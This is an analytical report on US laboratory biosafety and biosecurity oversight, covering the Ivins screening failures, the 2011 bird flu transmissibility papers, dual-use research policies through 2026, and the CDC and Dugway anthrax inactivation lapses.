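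The people who screened Ivins missed several clues. He had been seeing mental health professionals since 1978, and he named one psychiatrist on his disclosure forms, but background investigators neither interviewed her nor read her records. Ronald Schouten, a member of the panel, described other missed clues in a talk that Gustavson reported in *NTI Seminar*. Ivins had put question marks beside questions about depression and multiple personality disorder on his clearance forms, and nobody asked what he meant. Nobody read letters from his therapists either, because of their "length and illegibility."

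Ivins left his psychiatric history off the annual medical forms, so the institute's health staff knew less about it than his therapists did. The New York Sun's *Despite Demons, Ivins Stayed At High-Security Lab* reports that he wrote in a July 2000 email that a psychiatrist and a counsellor thought he might have paranoid personality disorder. That year a therapist stopped treating him because she feared he might kill someone, according to a lecture by the panel's chairman, *Insider Threat Behaviors in the Anthrax Mailings of 2001* (Saathoff, 2023).

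Saathoff also said that Ivins sought treatment outside the institute for an infected hand in October 2001 and did not report it. Saathoff believes the infection was anthrax. The treating doctor apparently took it for an ordinary skin infection, and the antibiotic that cured it works against both, so the diagnosis is uncertain. Staff had to report any medical problem, so not reporting the infection would have been a breach in either case.

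Supervisors and colleagues mostly saw an eccentric, well-liked man who juggled at children's parties and wrote poems for departing staff. The panel did not blame them for failing to guess what he told his psychiatrists, but it criticized them because many saw him deteriorate in the last months of his career and did not report it. The signs included a black eye from a drunken fall.

### Would joined records have stopped him?

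The panel concluded that the attacks could have been "anticipated—and prevented" (quoted in CIDRAP, 2011). Ivins's history would have disqualified him from a secret-level clearance under the existing rules, and without one he could not have worked with anthrax. This argument does not require anyone to have foreseen the letters. Ivins had signed several medical privacy waivers, so a background investigator could have called the psychiatrist he named. If one had, Ivins would probably have lost his access or never gained it.

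The panel, however, had the advantage of hindsight, because it searched one man's life for warning signs after the government had named him as a murderer. Its chairman had also advised the FBI on the case. A critique in The Hospitalist notes that psychologists' ethical guidelines warn against such dual roles because they risk bias. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012) reports that the panel itself rejected the idea of a bioterrorist profile.

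A bigger problem is that attackers are rare. The New York Sun put the number of scientists working with deadly toxins at about 14,000. If one of them were planning an attack, a screening test that wrongly flagged only 1% of the others would flag about 140 harmless people and might still miss the attacker. A test based on antidepressant prescriptions would do much worse, because so many harmless people take antidepressants. Specific threats to kill people would be a far better signal, but records of them are usually in a therapist's notes.

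The FBI's earlier suspicion of Steven Hatfill, a former researcher at the institute, shows how combining records can mislead investigators. He looked guilty because he'd had access to the Ames strain, knew how someone might spread anthrax by mail, and had filled several prescriptions in 2001 for Cipro, an antibiotic used against anthrax. But he was taking Cipro for a persistent infection, and he had never had access to the rooms that held RMR-1029. The government eventually paid him almost $6 million.

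Wider sharing of medical records could also discourage people from seeking help. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *How did anthrax suspect Ivins keep security clearance?*, an Army fact sheet said that workers could lose access to pathogens if they received outside medical treatment or took prescription drugs. A scientist who is becoming depressed then has a reason to avoid doctors, or to pay for one privately and leave the treatment off the form.

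A direct warning avoids some of these problems. In July 2008 Ivins told a therapy group that he had a gun, a bulletproof vest and a list of people who had wronged him. His therapist, Jean Duley, petitioned to have him committed, and police removed him from the institute the next day. Duley only needed to hear a specific threat and report it to someone with the power to act, which she could do without a shared database.

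The case for combining records is therefore strongest for information the screeners already had, such as the psychiatrist's name and the unread letters, although merging the safety and security offices would not have made anyone read the letters.

### Reliability programmes after the letters

A personnel reliability programme goes further than a background check. The US military developed these programmes for people who work with nuclear weapons. An official reviews each person's medical, personnel and security records, certifies the person as fit for the work, and can withdraw the certification at any time. Supervisors and colleagues must report worrying changes.

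After the letters, the Army adopted a version called biosurety for its biological laboratories, which manages personnel reliability together with safety, physical security and the control of stocks. According to the fact sheet, supervisors and fellow workers would have evaluated Ivins continuously, and a supervisor could suspend the access of anyone who seemed to be under great stress. Yet the Army let him work with the Ames strain until 1 November 2007, the day the FBI searched his home. CBS News reported that in March 2008 he spilled a milder strain on his trousers and went home to wash them before reporting it, and that the Army then barred him from its other laboratories too.

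Some of the changes after his death addressed the gaps in screening. In 2009, the Army began requiring periodic reinvestigation of people with clearances. The behavioural panel later made 14 recommendations, including that employers require consent to the release of medical records as a condition of a clearance, according to The Washington Times (2011).

The government also considered whether every laboratory with select agents should have a reliability programme. The National Academies' *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) called personnel issues among the most difficult and controversial in laboratory security. That year the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, recommended against a formal national programme. It judged the evidence that such programmes stop malicious insiders too limited to justify the burden on research.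 It preferred to have institutions strengthen their own practices and encourage staff to raise concerns.

*Lessons not learned* (2013), an opinion article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, ridiculed this approach. It doubted that a supportive workplace would lead a troubled researcher with malevolent intentions to give up access voluntarily, or that managers with little mental health training would recognize one who didn't. The first objection is good, because someone planning an attack has strong reason to keep quiet. The second also applies to a formal programme, which relies on the same managers and colleagues to report what they see.

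The government later chose a middle course, requiring employers to do extra screening of people with access to Tier 1 agents. A Pentagon advisory panel on workplace violence recommended trying to prevent violence rather than predict it, according to FAS's *Violent Behavior Cannot Be Reliably Predicted, Panel Says*.

One preventive measure is to bar people from working alone with the most dangerous agents. If the Justice Department is right about Ivins, he prepared the spores over several nights in the laboratory, which would have been much harder with a colleague in the room. Such a rule takes staff time and wouldn't stop someone from pocketing a trace to grow elsewhere. But it applies to everyone, requires no psychiatric records, and means somebody is there to help when a scientist has an accident at night.

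## The 2011 bird flu experiments and the review of dual-use research

Locks, background checks and rules against working alone make it harder to take microbes out of a laboratory, but they do not stop researchers from publishing dangerous knowledge. In 2011 two research groups prepared to publish experiments in which they had made a bird flu virus able to spread through the air between mammals. Several reviewers had checked beforehand that the groups could do the work safely. The US government first asked its biosecurity advisers about misuse after the groups had made the viruses and submitted their manuscripts to journals.

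### Flu in ferrets

By 2011 the bird flu virus H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. Most had caught it from birds, and it rarely passed between people. Some virologists doubted that it could ever spread easily between people. Two NIH-funded groups, Ron Fouchier's at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, tested this in ferrets, which catch and spread flu much as people do.

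Each group produced a virus that spread through the air between ferrets in separate cages. Fouchier's was a modified H5N1, and Kawaoka's was a hybrid of H5N1 and the 2009 pandemic flu virus. None of the ferrets that caught either virus through the air died. The results made it much harder to argue that H5N1 could never adapt to mammals, but they don't show that either virus would spread between people.

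Supporters said the work would help health officials recognize dangerous changes in wild viruses and give governments a reason to prepare vaccines. Critics replied that surveillance of poultry was too slow and patchy to make much use of the results, and that an altered virus could escape or someone could repeat the work to cause harm. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) describes how the argument has continued since. Some scientists think less dangerous stand-ins for the real virus could provide many of the same benefits, but virologists caution that stand-ins often fail to reproduce how infectious a virus is or how the body responds to it.

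### What reviewers asked before the work

At Wisconsin, the IBC approved the genetic modification after the university's biosafety office had assessed the risks. The select agent programme had approved the high-containment laboratories. In the Netherlands, national regulators of genetically modified organisms licensed Fouchier's work and set its containment requirements. Other reviewers considered the treatment of the ferrets, and NIH reviewers judged the scientific merit of the proposals.

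These reviewers asked whether the laboratories could contain the virus, whether the science was good, and whether the groups would treat the animals properly. Nobody had a clear duty to ask whether the results would be dangerous to publish, or whether anyone should make such a virus.

In 2004 the National Research Council's report *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* had already recommended reviewing seven types of "experiments of concern" before they began, including those that would make a pathogen more transmissible or change which species it can infect. It proposed that institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) do the first review. The government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity but by 2011 had still not required review before experiments began.

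The separation of safety from security doesn't explain the Wisconsin case well. Kawaoka's paper describes a university biosecurity task force that regularly reviewed the laboratory's research and covered safety, facilities, compliance, security and health. The people responsible for safety and for security were therefore already in frequent contact with the laboratory. Merging them into one committee would probably have changed little unless that committee also had to decide whether the experiment was worth its risks.

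### The advisory board changes its mind

In autumn 2011 the government asked the advisory board to examine both manuscripts. That December the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out details that could help someone repeat the experiments. It had never before recommended withholding details from a paper. In 2005 it had reviewed a paper on the reconstructed 1918 pandemic flu virus and supported publication.

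Fouchier, Kawaoka and other leading flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in January 2012, but it lasted about a year. In February, WHO convened a meeting in Geneva, mostly of flu researchers and public health officials. The participants favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay, partly because nobody had a workable system for giving the withheld details to the scientists and officials who needed them while keeping them from everyone else.

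The board met again at the end of March to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for full publication of Fouchier's. The revisions made it clearer that the viruses had not killed ferrets infected through the air. Fouchier had earlier told a reporter that his virus was probably one of the most dangerous anyone could make. The board also heard new evidence about the benefits for surveillance, and concluded that the papers would not immediately enable misuse. Michael Osterholm, who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that the choice of speakers and agenda had favoured publication.

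The Dutch government treated Fouchier's manuscript as an export of sensitive technology and insisted that he get a licence before sending it to *Science*. He applied under protest and received one in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The board may have been right both times, given what it knew at each meeting. But a reviewer who first sees an experiment at publication has few options. The board could recommend publishing everything, some of it or nothing. None of these choices would have removed the viruses from the laboratories or made an accident with them less likely. Even withholding the papers would not have kept the results fully secret, because Fouchier had described his at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and other people had read the manuscripts. Before the work began, a reviewer could have asked for a safer strain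 or a different experiment, or advised NIH not to pay for it.

Early review also has a weakness, because the reviewer has to guess the result. The board became less worried once it understood the data better, so a strict early reviewer might have stopped work that turned out less dangerous than expected. A lenient one might approve a proposal that looks harmless but produces a dangerous result. Someone therefore needs to assess the risk before the work starts and again when the results change it.

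### Moving the review earlier

The government issued its first DURC policy on 29 March 2012, the day the board's second meeting began. Four more policies or frameworks have followed.

| Year | Research covered | Who reviews the danger |
|---|---|---|
| **2012** | Federally funded work with 15 listed agents and seven kinds of experiment | The funding agency |
| **2014** | The same agents and experiments at institutions with federal funding | The institution, which reports to the funder |
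| **2017** | Work likely to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen | A health department panel, if the funder refers the project |
| **2024** | Both types of research, with many more agents | The institution and the funder, with a further federal review for pandemic pathogens |
| **2026** | Work with any biological agent that might have one of seven outcomes | The scientist, the institution and a single federal body |

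The 2012 policy required agencies to search their own portfolios for dual-use work. The 2014 policy, which took effect a year later, gave universities part of that job. A scientist working with one of the 15 agents had to refer the project to an institutional review entity, a committee of at least five people with enough expertise to assess the potential for misuse. If the committee judged the project to be DURC, it worked with the scientist on a plan to reduce the risk, and the funder had to approve the plan. The plan could change the experiment, tighten security or set out how to communicate the results.

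The 2017 framework dealt with a smaller and more alarming group of experiments. It ended a pause, begun in October 2014, on new government funding for work that might make flu and certain coronaviruses more dangerous. *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* (Gillum, Tran and colleagues, 2024) quotes the framework's definitions. A potential pandemic pathogen is probably able to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. An enhanced one results from increasing a pathogen's ability to spread or cause disease. Unmodified viruses from nature do not count as enhanced, however dangerous they are.

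A panel at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) advised on funding for such projects. It considered whether the benefits justified the risks, whether the laboratory could work safely and securely, and whether a safer method could answer the same question. The Congressional Research Service lists the framework as covering both biosafety and biosecurity, but lists the DURC policies under biosecurity and the dangerous use of knowledge.

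The panel could review only what funders sent it, so the agency that wanted to fund a project also decided whether anyone outside the agency would examine it. Funders sent very little, and according to the libertarian magazine Reason (2025), the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them. It approved further bird flu research by Kawaoka and Fouchier. Reason also argues that the panel should have reviewed NIH-funded work on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, China, which never reached it. NIH maintained that this work did not meet the definition.

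### One project, two committees

If Kawaoka's group had proposed its ferret experiment in 2018, the university would have had to review it twice. After the usual IBC review, the review entity would have considered the risk of misuse, because H5N1 was one of the 15 listed agents and greater transmissibility was one of the seven listed effects. NIH could then have referred the project to the HHS panel for a third review.

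The same committee could do both university reviews. The 2014 policy allowed an institution to set up a new committee, use a suitably qualified IBC or rely on a committee elsewhere. Under the University of Utah's IBC procedure for dual-use work, for example, the review entity also decides the biosafety level for a new microbe that has none. The people who review research for possible misuse at Utah therefore also make one of the central decisions about preventing accidents.

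It is hard to establish how many institutions gave both jobs to one committee. The best available evidence is a spring 2024 survey by Gillum, Tran and colleagues, which asked US biosafety and biosecurity staff about their own roles. Of the 445 who answered those questions, 306 had duties in both fields, 92 only in biosafety and 14 only in biosecurity. The survey went to members of a biosafety association and to institutional biosafety committee contacts, so it probably missed some security specialists. Even so, the two jobs evidently overlap a great deal.

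These people often spend less time on biosecurity than on biosafety. Of the 295 respondents who described how they divided their time, 205 spent about three-quarters or more of it on biosafety, and only 17 spent that much on biosecurity. A university can therefore formally combine the two functions while its staff spend most of their time preventing accidents. Fifty people told Gillum and colleagues that they did not know whether their workplace did research subject to the DURC policy.

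Some institutions did more than the policy required. Just over half of the academic respondents who answered the question said their institution also reviewed experiments the policy didn't cover for dual-use risk, compared with 28% of those at commercial organizations.

Using one committee can save time and help members notice when a safety decision creates a security problem. But the reviewers still aren't independent of the research, because review entities, like IBCs, usually belong to the university that would receive the grant. The 2014 policy required members involved in a project to sit out its review, which removes the most direct conflict of interest but not the university's own.

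### The Boston University virus

In October 2022, researchers at Boston University posted a study of why the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus caused milder disease than the original strain. They made a hybrid, or chimeric, virus by combining Omicron's spike protein with the rest of the original virus. Among infected mice from a strain bred to be highly susceptible, the hybrid killed 80%, the original virus killed all, and Omicron killed none. Newspapers soon reported that scientists had made a new, deadlier COVID virus.

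The university said its IBC and the Boston Public Health Commission had approved the work, which took place in a high-containment laboratory. It denied that the researchers had made the virus more dangerous, noting that the hybrid killed fewer mice than the original strain. It also said it had no duty to tell NIH about the experiments because it had paid for them itself. The paper acknowledged NIH grants, but the university said these had only helped develop tools and methods.

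The NIH institute for infectious diseases, which funded the experiments, learned of them from the news. Emily Erbelding, a division head there, told the health news site STAT that neither the grant applications nor the progress reports had made the plans clear. She said the institute would have wanted to discuss the work in advance and could have sent it to the HHS panel if it involved an enhanced pandemic pathogen.

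Whether it met the definition depends partly on which virus the hybrid is compared with. In mice, the hybrid was less lethal than the original virus but far more lethal than Omicron, the variant then circulating. The 2017 definition referred to enhancing "a pathogen" without specifying which is the baseline when an experiment combines two. The mouse results are also weak evidence of how the hybrid would behave in people.

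I think the university could reasonably argue that it had followed the rules, and the funder that the rules should have brought the experiment to its attention. The 2014 policy did not require a misuse review because the COVID-19 virus was not one of its 15 listed agents. The 2017 framework depended on the funder to refer the project, but the funder did not know about it. Eleven years after the bird flu manuscripts, local reviewers had again approved the containment, and the federal argument about whether the experiment was acceptable again began after the virus existed.

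GAO examined this oversight in its January 2023 report, *HHS Could Improve Oversight of Research Involving Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. The framework applied when someone could "reasonably anticipate" that research would create such a pathogen, but HHS had not given funders a standard for judging this, so two agencies could treat the same proposal differently. GAO recommended that HHS develop a standard and tell researchers, Congress and the public more about its reviews. According to the Congressional Research Service, GAO and the advisory board also called that year for extending oversight to some privately funded research.

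Many scientists feared that wider oversight would go too far. *Oversight of Pathogen Research Must Be Carefully Calibrated and Clearly Defined*, a response to proposals for such oversight, warned that without a clear definition of which experiments need review, unnecessary reviews would obstruct critical research. It supported including members of the public on IBCs but called for balancing transparency against the need to protect scientists from attack. GAO and these scientists disagreed about how much to review, but both wanted a clearer rule for which experiments to submit.

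### The order of 2025 and the policy of 2026

The White House tried to combine the DURC and pandemic-pathogen rules in May 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service, the new policy covered both biosafety and biosecurity from a project's proposal to its end. Universities had a year to prepare.

Some of the people who would have to carry out the policy found it unworkable. In October 2024, Gillum, Knight and Vogel gathered 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers in Reno for two days. Participants supported the policy's goals but said that it left key terms undefined, and that funding agencies had not explained what they expected of inspections or risk plans. They worried that two universities could interpret the same text differently and so review different research. They also raised concerns about the cost, because the policy came with no funding.

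The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave officials 120 days to revise or replace it. The order also suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful in specified ways. On 7 May, NIH stopped accepting applications for such research and withdrew its instructions for implementing the 2024 policy. The deadline for a replacement passed in September 2025.

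The replacement came more than ten months late. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and for life-science research in listed countries of concern, or abroad with listed institutions or people. Its seven dangerous outcomes closely match the seven effects in the 2014 policy, including greater transmissibility and a changed range of hosts. But they now apply to any biological agent, and research that meets the definition is denied federal funding instead of requiring a risk plan. A proposal like the 2011 ferret experiments would almost certainly be ineligible.

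Research that only might produce one of these outcomes can still receive money after review, which starts much earlier than it did in 2011:

1. Before applying, the scientist states in writing whether the project meets either definition. If it may, the scientist and the institution's review entity complete an initial analysis of risks and benefits.
2. If the funder is interested, they prepare a full assessment and a plan to ensure that the work does not become dangerous gain-of-function research.
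3. A single federal review body examines the material and makes a recommendation to the funder, if practicable within 90 days.
4. After funding starts, the review entity checks the project at least once a year. If the work may have become prohibited research, the scientist must halt it and notify the institution and the funder within 24 hours.

The last step covers unexpected results, which a review of proposals alone would miss. A scientist or institution that fails to recognize and report one can lose current federal funding and eligibility for more for up to five years. This penalty encourages reporting, but reporting also stops the scientist's own experiment, so a scientist with an ambiguous result has a strong incentive to interpret it as harmless.

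*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, hosted by HHS's Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), says that it combines several complex and subjective policies into one clear standard. It answers part of GAO's complaint by clarifying that research "has the potential" for an outcome if relevant experts would generally expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". But the outcome also has to threaten "significant negative societal consequences", and universities could still disagree about what qualifies, because the examples range from a surge in hospital admissions to lost trade in a farm product.

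The new review body combines accident and misuse prevention. Its members are to include specialists in biosafety, biosecurity, cybersecurity, medicine and law enforcement, and none may have a conflict of interest. The policy calls it an "independent third-party" body. It is independent of the laboratories but less clearly independent of the funding agencies, because they set it up and receive its advice, and government officials sit on it.

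Universities still review biosafety and dual-use risks separately. The U.S. government encourages them to put members of their institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) on the body that reviews dual-use research, but does not require it. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), released in August, proposes to extend the biosafety guidelines that IBCs follow from genetic engineering to all biohazards and to reduce the paperwork for low-risk research. If NIH adopts the proposal, IBCs will have to review more work on dangerous microbes that have not been genetically modified, and some projects will still need both reviews.

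Much of the review system was still unfinished in late 2026. The policy gave agencies until 18 October to set up the federal review body and until 17 November to issue guidance. Universities have until 16 January 2027 to set up their review entities. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says that projects NIH has flagged as potentially dangerous will stay paused until the agency establishes its own requirements. A week after the November deadline, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for researchers, still described these projects as paused and advised institutions to watch for guidance.

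Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports that infectious disease and biosafety experts fear the ban will weaken preparation for future outbreaks. Supporters of the ferret experiments raised the same concern in 2011. The ban makes it more pressing because a project that meets the definition cannot be approved, even if its benefits are large or its laboratory is excellent.

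The policy also leaves part of the Boston University problem unsolved. A university that receives federal life-science money must now check all its research against the definitions, including projects it funds with its own money. But it only has to report potentially dangerous self-funded work to its main federal funder once a year. A university could approve such an experiment, make the virus and tell the funder months later without missing a deadline.

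## Anthrax accidents at the CDC and the US Army in 2014 and 2015

In 2014 and 2015, four serious lapses came to light at US government laboratories. In two of these lapses, staff had sent out anthrax that they wrongly believed they had killed. Killing a microbe while preserving the parts that scientists want to study is called inactivation. It matters for security as well as safety because the select agent rules cover a laboratory that holds even one live anthrax spore, but not one that holds only dead anthrax. Whoever certifies that a sample is dead therefore also decides, in effect, that the security rules no longer apply to it.

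### A borrowed recipe at the CDC

On 5 June 2014, a scientist in a CDC bioterrorism laboratory in Atlanta treated eight select agents, including anthrax, with chemicals. The laboratory was testing whether a mass spectrometer, which can identify bacteria from their proteins, would detect anthrax faster than existing methods. The procedure came from another CDC laboratory, which had used it on *Brucella*, a bacterium that does not form spores. Anthrax forms spores, which can survive chemicals that kill ordinary cells.

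After ten minutes of treatment, the scientist spread some of each extract on plates to see whether anything grew. The *Brucella* laboratory waited 48 hours for this test, but the scientist had understood from a telephone call that 24 hours were enough. Nothing had grown after 24 hours, so the scientist moved the extracts from the level 3 laboratory to level 2 laboratories, where people took fewer precautions.

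The CDC discovered the mistake by luck. The scientist had planned to sterilize the plates and throw them away, but had trouble opening the sterilizer's door and put them back in the incubator. On 13 June a colleague took them out and saw anthrax growing on one. CDC (2014), the agency's own review, states that nobody would have noticed if the plates had gone into the sterilizer. GAO reported that up to 70 staff may have been exposed. None fell ill, and the danger was probably small, because the extracts that left the room had spent 24 hours in the chemicals. In later tests, that treatment killed all the ordinary cells and nearly all of the spores.

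According to the review, the main cause was the lack of a written plan approved by senior staff. The review also noted that the same laboratory had made a similar mistake in 2006, when it sent live anthrax to two other laboratories in what it thought were harmless DNA samples. The laboratory then adopted new checks for DNA samples. In 2014 the scientist knew that anthrax DNA had to be filtered before it left the room, but assumed that protein extracts did not, because the borrowed recipe didn't mention filtering.

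The CDC used security video and records from the card readers on its doors to work out who might have been exposed. The records were incomplete, partly because staff sometimes followed a colleague through a door without swiping their own cards. This security lapse slowed the medical response to a safety accident.

### Bird flu and smallpox

As the CDC was finishing that review, its leaders learned that another of its laboratories had contaminated a mild bird flu virus with H5N1, the deadly type used in the ferret experiments. CDC's *Report on the Inadvertent Cross-Contamination and Shipment of a Laboratory Specimen* (2014) dates the mistake to 17 January 2014. The scientist described handling the viruses one after the other and disinfecting the cabinet in between, which would have taken at least 90 minutes. But according to the door and freezer records, the scientist left the suite 51 minutes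 after opening the freezer, and that time included a shower. The scientist admitted being in a hurry to get to a noon meeting.

In March the CDC sent some of the contaminated virus to an agriculture department poultry laboratory in Georgia, where chickens died that should have survived. The laboratory told the CDC team's leader on 23 May that the sample contained H5N1. The leader's team confirmed this the same day, but the leader did not tell any superior for a month. Meanwhile another CDC team kept working with the virus, and that team's puzzling results prompted the leader to call the branch chief. The select agent officials and the CDC's senior leadership heard about it on 9 July, nearly seven weeks after the poultry laboratory's warning. No people are known to have been exposed, because both CDC teams and the poultry laboratory had worked at the containment level that H5N1 requires.

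The team leader had reasoned that there was nothing to report because the virus had never escaped containment. This reasoning covered the danger of infection but not the legal question. Sending a select agent without approval is a violation even if the recipient contains it well, and some of the CDC rooms that received the virus were not registered for select agents. The official guidance was little help because it did not describe an unauthorized transfer as something to report.

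The smallpox vials forgotten on the NIH campus were in a cold room that Food and Drug Administration (FDA) laboratories shared, and nobody was responsible for everything in it. FDA (2016) counted 321 other old vials stored with them in 12 cardboard boxes. Nobody fell ill. The FDA had not fully searched its laboratories in 1980, after smallpox was eradicated, or in 2003, when the new select agent rules took effect.

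The scientist who found the vials during the move told a division director within about half an hour, but the two left the boxes in place while they waited for the director's supervisor to return to her office. The news took about five hours to reach the NIH official responsible for select agents. The supervisor then carried the boxes to another building by hand.

NIH later appointed an outside panel, which found that a stricter rule about mould might have led an inspector to the smallpox vials earlier. According to CIDRAP's *Panel's smallpox sample probe yields policy recommendations, lingering questions*, the laboratory inspection checklist already mentioned cardboard, which can grow mould in a cold room, but did not make clear what was acceptable. *Report of the Blue Ribbon Panel*, by the panel's chairman, Bernard, also lists unclear responsibilities between NIH and the FDA among the causes.

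### Live anthrax from Dugway

Dugway Proving Ground, an Army test site in Utah, supplied killed anthrax to laboratories developing detectors and other defences. Its staff irradiated the spores, tested part of each batch for growth, and issued a "death certificate" if nothing grew. In May 2015 a company bidding for a contract to supply detectors checked its sample before use and found live anthrax.

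The U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015) traced the problem back more than a decade. Dugway had produced 86 batches since 2004 and still had 33 of them, of which 17 contained live spores. Samples from those 17 had reached 194 laboratories in all 50 states and nine foreign countries. GAO counted 575 shipments. Hassell (2015), a Defense Department official, told Congress in *Opening Statement* that 31 people had begun preventive treatment and that there were no known infections. The spores were few, in liquid and securely packed.

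Investigators could not trace the failure to a single step. The irradiation equipment had broken down several times. Staff also tested only a small volume of each batch, and did so soon after irradiation, when damaged spores may not yet have recovered enough to grow. If a batch contained ten live spores, scattered at random, a test of 5% of the batch would have about a 60% chance of missing all ten (0.95^10). Staff could be certain only by testing the whole batch, which would leave nothing to ship.

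The Defense Department's review in July 2015 found that the staff appeared to have followed their protocols correctly but that the protocols were deficient, according to Inside Defense. But the Army's investigation, finished that December, found that staff did not always follow the rules, and that some had manipulated or carelessly produced documents used to certify that the anthrax was dead. Leaders had blamed outsiders for earlier mishaps or played them down in reports to headquarters. The investigators also found contamination outside the containment equipment in one laboratory, after which the CDC suspended Dugway's registration.

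The Army's report recommended that the service consider holding 12 people accountable, including two former commanders. One commander had "repeatedly deflected blame", according to a passage quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Army says failures in leadership at biodefense lab led to mishandled anthrax* (2016). PBS's *Safety flaws at Army lab led to mistaken shipments of live anthrax* reports that the Army promoted this officer after the posting at Dugway.

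### Why didn't the inspections catch this?

The two CDC laboratories and Dugway were registered and had controlled entry and vetted staff. But inspectors found none of the four problems, which came to light because of a jammed door, a dead flock of chickens, an office move and a cautious customer.

One explanation is that inspectors looked for the wrong things. The Army's investigators found that inspectors at its laboratories read written procedures and checked the rooms' condition and cleanliness, but did not review the protocols for producing killed anthrax. They came only every two or three years, and laboratories tended to scale back work with select agents before an announced visit. An expert at a 2016 GAO meeting said the select agent programme had originally focused more on security than on safety. The expert was discussing why only some microbes trigger incident reports, but the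 same priority could explain why inspectors paid so little attention to inactivation.

This explanation fits Dugway well but not the CDC's anthrax accident, because that experiment was new and had no written plan for an inspector to read. Finding a fault also does little good if nobody acts on it. CIDRAP's *CDC to review lab safety; DoD paints anthrax leaks as system failure* reports that a newspaper investigation found the CDC had let some laboratories operate for years despite repeated violations.

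Another explanation is that there was no validated standard for killing anthrax and checking that it was dead. Each of the four Defense Department laboratories that made killed anthrax used its own methods. An inspector who did read Dugway's protocol would have had no standard to compare it with. However, the other three laboratories lacked a standard too, and none of their 63 batches available for testing contained live anthrax. Dugway's much larger production, combined with its small test samples, probably explains the difference.

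The CDC's scientists had less excuse. Reliable ways of killing anthrax were already in print, and two published studies of the same kind of test had filtered out the spores. One of them had found that the formic acid method did not sterilize anthrax. A national standard might have alerted the laboratory to this, but a literature search would have done so too.

The third explanation, that warnings did not reach the people who needed them, accounts for the most failures. The CDC's bioterrorism laboratory applied the lesson of 2006 only to DNA. The flu team's leader kept the poultry laboratory's warning from superiors and from the other team using the virus. Dugway's leaders softened bad news before passing it to headquarters. The military laboratories reported through four chains of command, and the Army's investigators blamed this structure for poor data sharing and for the differences in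 procedure.

Even a warning that reaches other laboratories may not be enough. In July 2014 the CDC promised that its select agent staff would press laboratories nationwide to use proven inactivation methods and to test samples before sending them out. Ten months later, a company found live anthrax in a sample from Dugway. Dugway was already testing its samples and believed the results, so its staff would not have learned from a general reminder to test that anything was wrong.

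### What GAO found

GAO had been warning about the oversight of these laboratories for years. According to Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*, GAO concluded in July 2014 that no federal body was responsible for planning and overseeing high-containment laboratories as a whole. GAO called the existing oversight fragmented and self-policing.

In March 2016, GAO published a review of eight departments and 15 agencies that owned such laboratories. Five departments and nine agencies had policies that lacked at least one basic element, such as incident reporting, training or inventory control. Senior officials at five departments did not routinely see inspection results, and those at four did not routinely see incident reports, usually because no rule required it. Six departments generally agreed with all of GAO's recommendations, while the other two said some needed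 no further action.

That August, GAO reported that inactivation had failed at least 21 times from 2003 to 2015. The select agent programme had initially told GAO of ten failures, and GAO found the other 11 in the programme's own database. The programme had received reports of all 21, but its form had no category for failed inactivation, so officials could not easily find them or look for common causes. The true total is still unknown because laboratories generally did not have to report failures with microbes that were neither listed nor genetically modified. GAO found one such failure, with tuberculosis, that only the laboratory had known about.

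GAO also found that the programme had referred failures at various laboratories for further investigation, but not two 2014 failures at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the CDC. The programme had no written criteria for referrals, so this may have been inconsistency, although it looks like favouritism. In October 2017 GAO reported the underlying problem, that the programme was not structurally independent of all the laboratories it inspected. In *Security Lapses in Handling of Deadly Pathogens*, Zimmer quotes GAO's conclusion that the programme "does not meet our key elements of effective oversight".

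HHS and the agriculture department agreed with the August 2016 recommendations and carried them out over the next few years. The table draws on CDC, Hassell and GAO's later checks.

| | Main changes | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| **CDC** | Suspended the bioterrorism laboratory's select agent work, temporarily stopped material leaving level 3 and 4 laboratories, appointed a laboratory safety director and brought in outside advisers | In December 2014, staff mixed up samples and may have sent live Ebola virus to a lower-level laboratory |
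| **Defense Department** | Put the Secretary of the Army in charge of biosafety for its select agent laboratories and set up a joint inspection team | Senior department officials still did not routinely receive inspection results from laboratories without select agents |
| **Select agent programme** | Defined inactivation, issued guidance on it, added "inactivation failure" to the reporting form and wrote enforcement criteria | The CDC and the agriculture department still run it |

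The Army investigation produced 35 recommendations, and GAO's *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018) found that the Defense Department had made progress on them. The 2020 edition of the national biosafety manual included guidance on keeping records of inactivated samples, so that laboratories could trace any that turned out to contain live pathogens.

### Separation and independence

The bird flu case comes closest to a failure caused by separating safety from security. The team leader considered whether the virus had escaped, a safety question, but not whether the recipients had permission to hold it, a security question. A single checklist covering both would probably have prompted a report in May. But the CDC did not need to merge two offices to get that report, because its internal select agent office could have dealt with the violation if anyone had called. That office had only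 four people for the CDC's main campus, one of them assigned to security, and the review judged this inadequate.

There was a similar gap in the rules on inactivation. Security rules closely controlled live anthrax but stopped applying once a scientist declared it dead, and inspectors paid little attention to how the scientist had determined this. A security officer at Dugway could have followed every rule while the lab mailed out live anthrax. Closing this gap requires security staff to treat the laboratory test for inactivation as part of their own controls, which is easier if they work closely with the people who understand the test.

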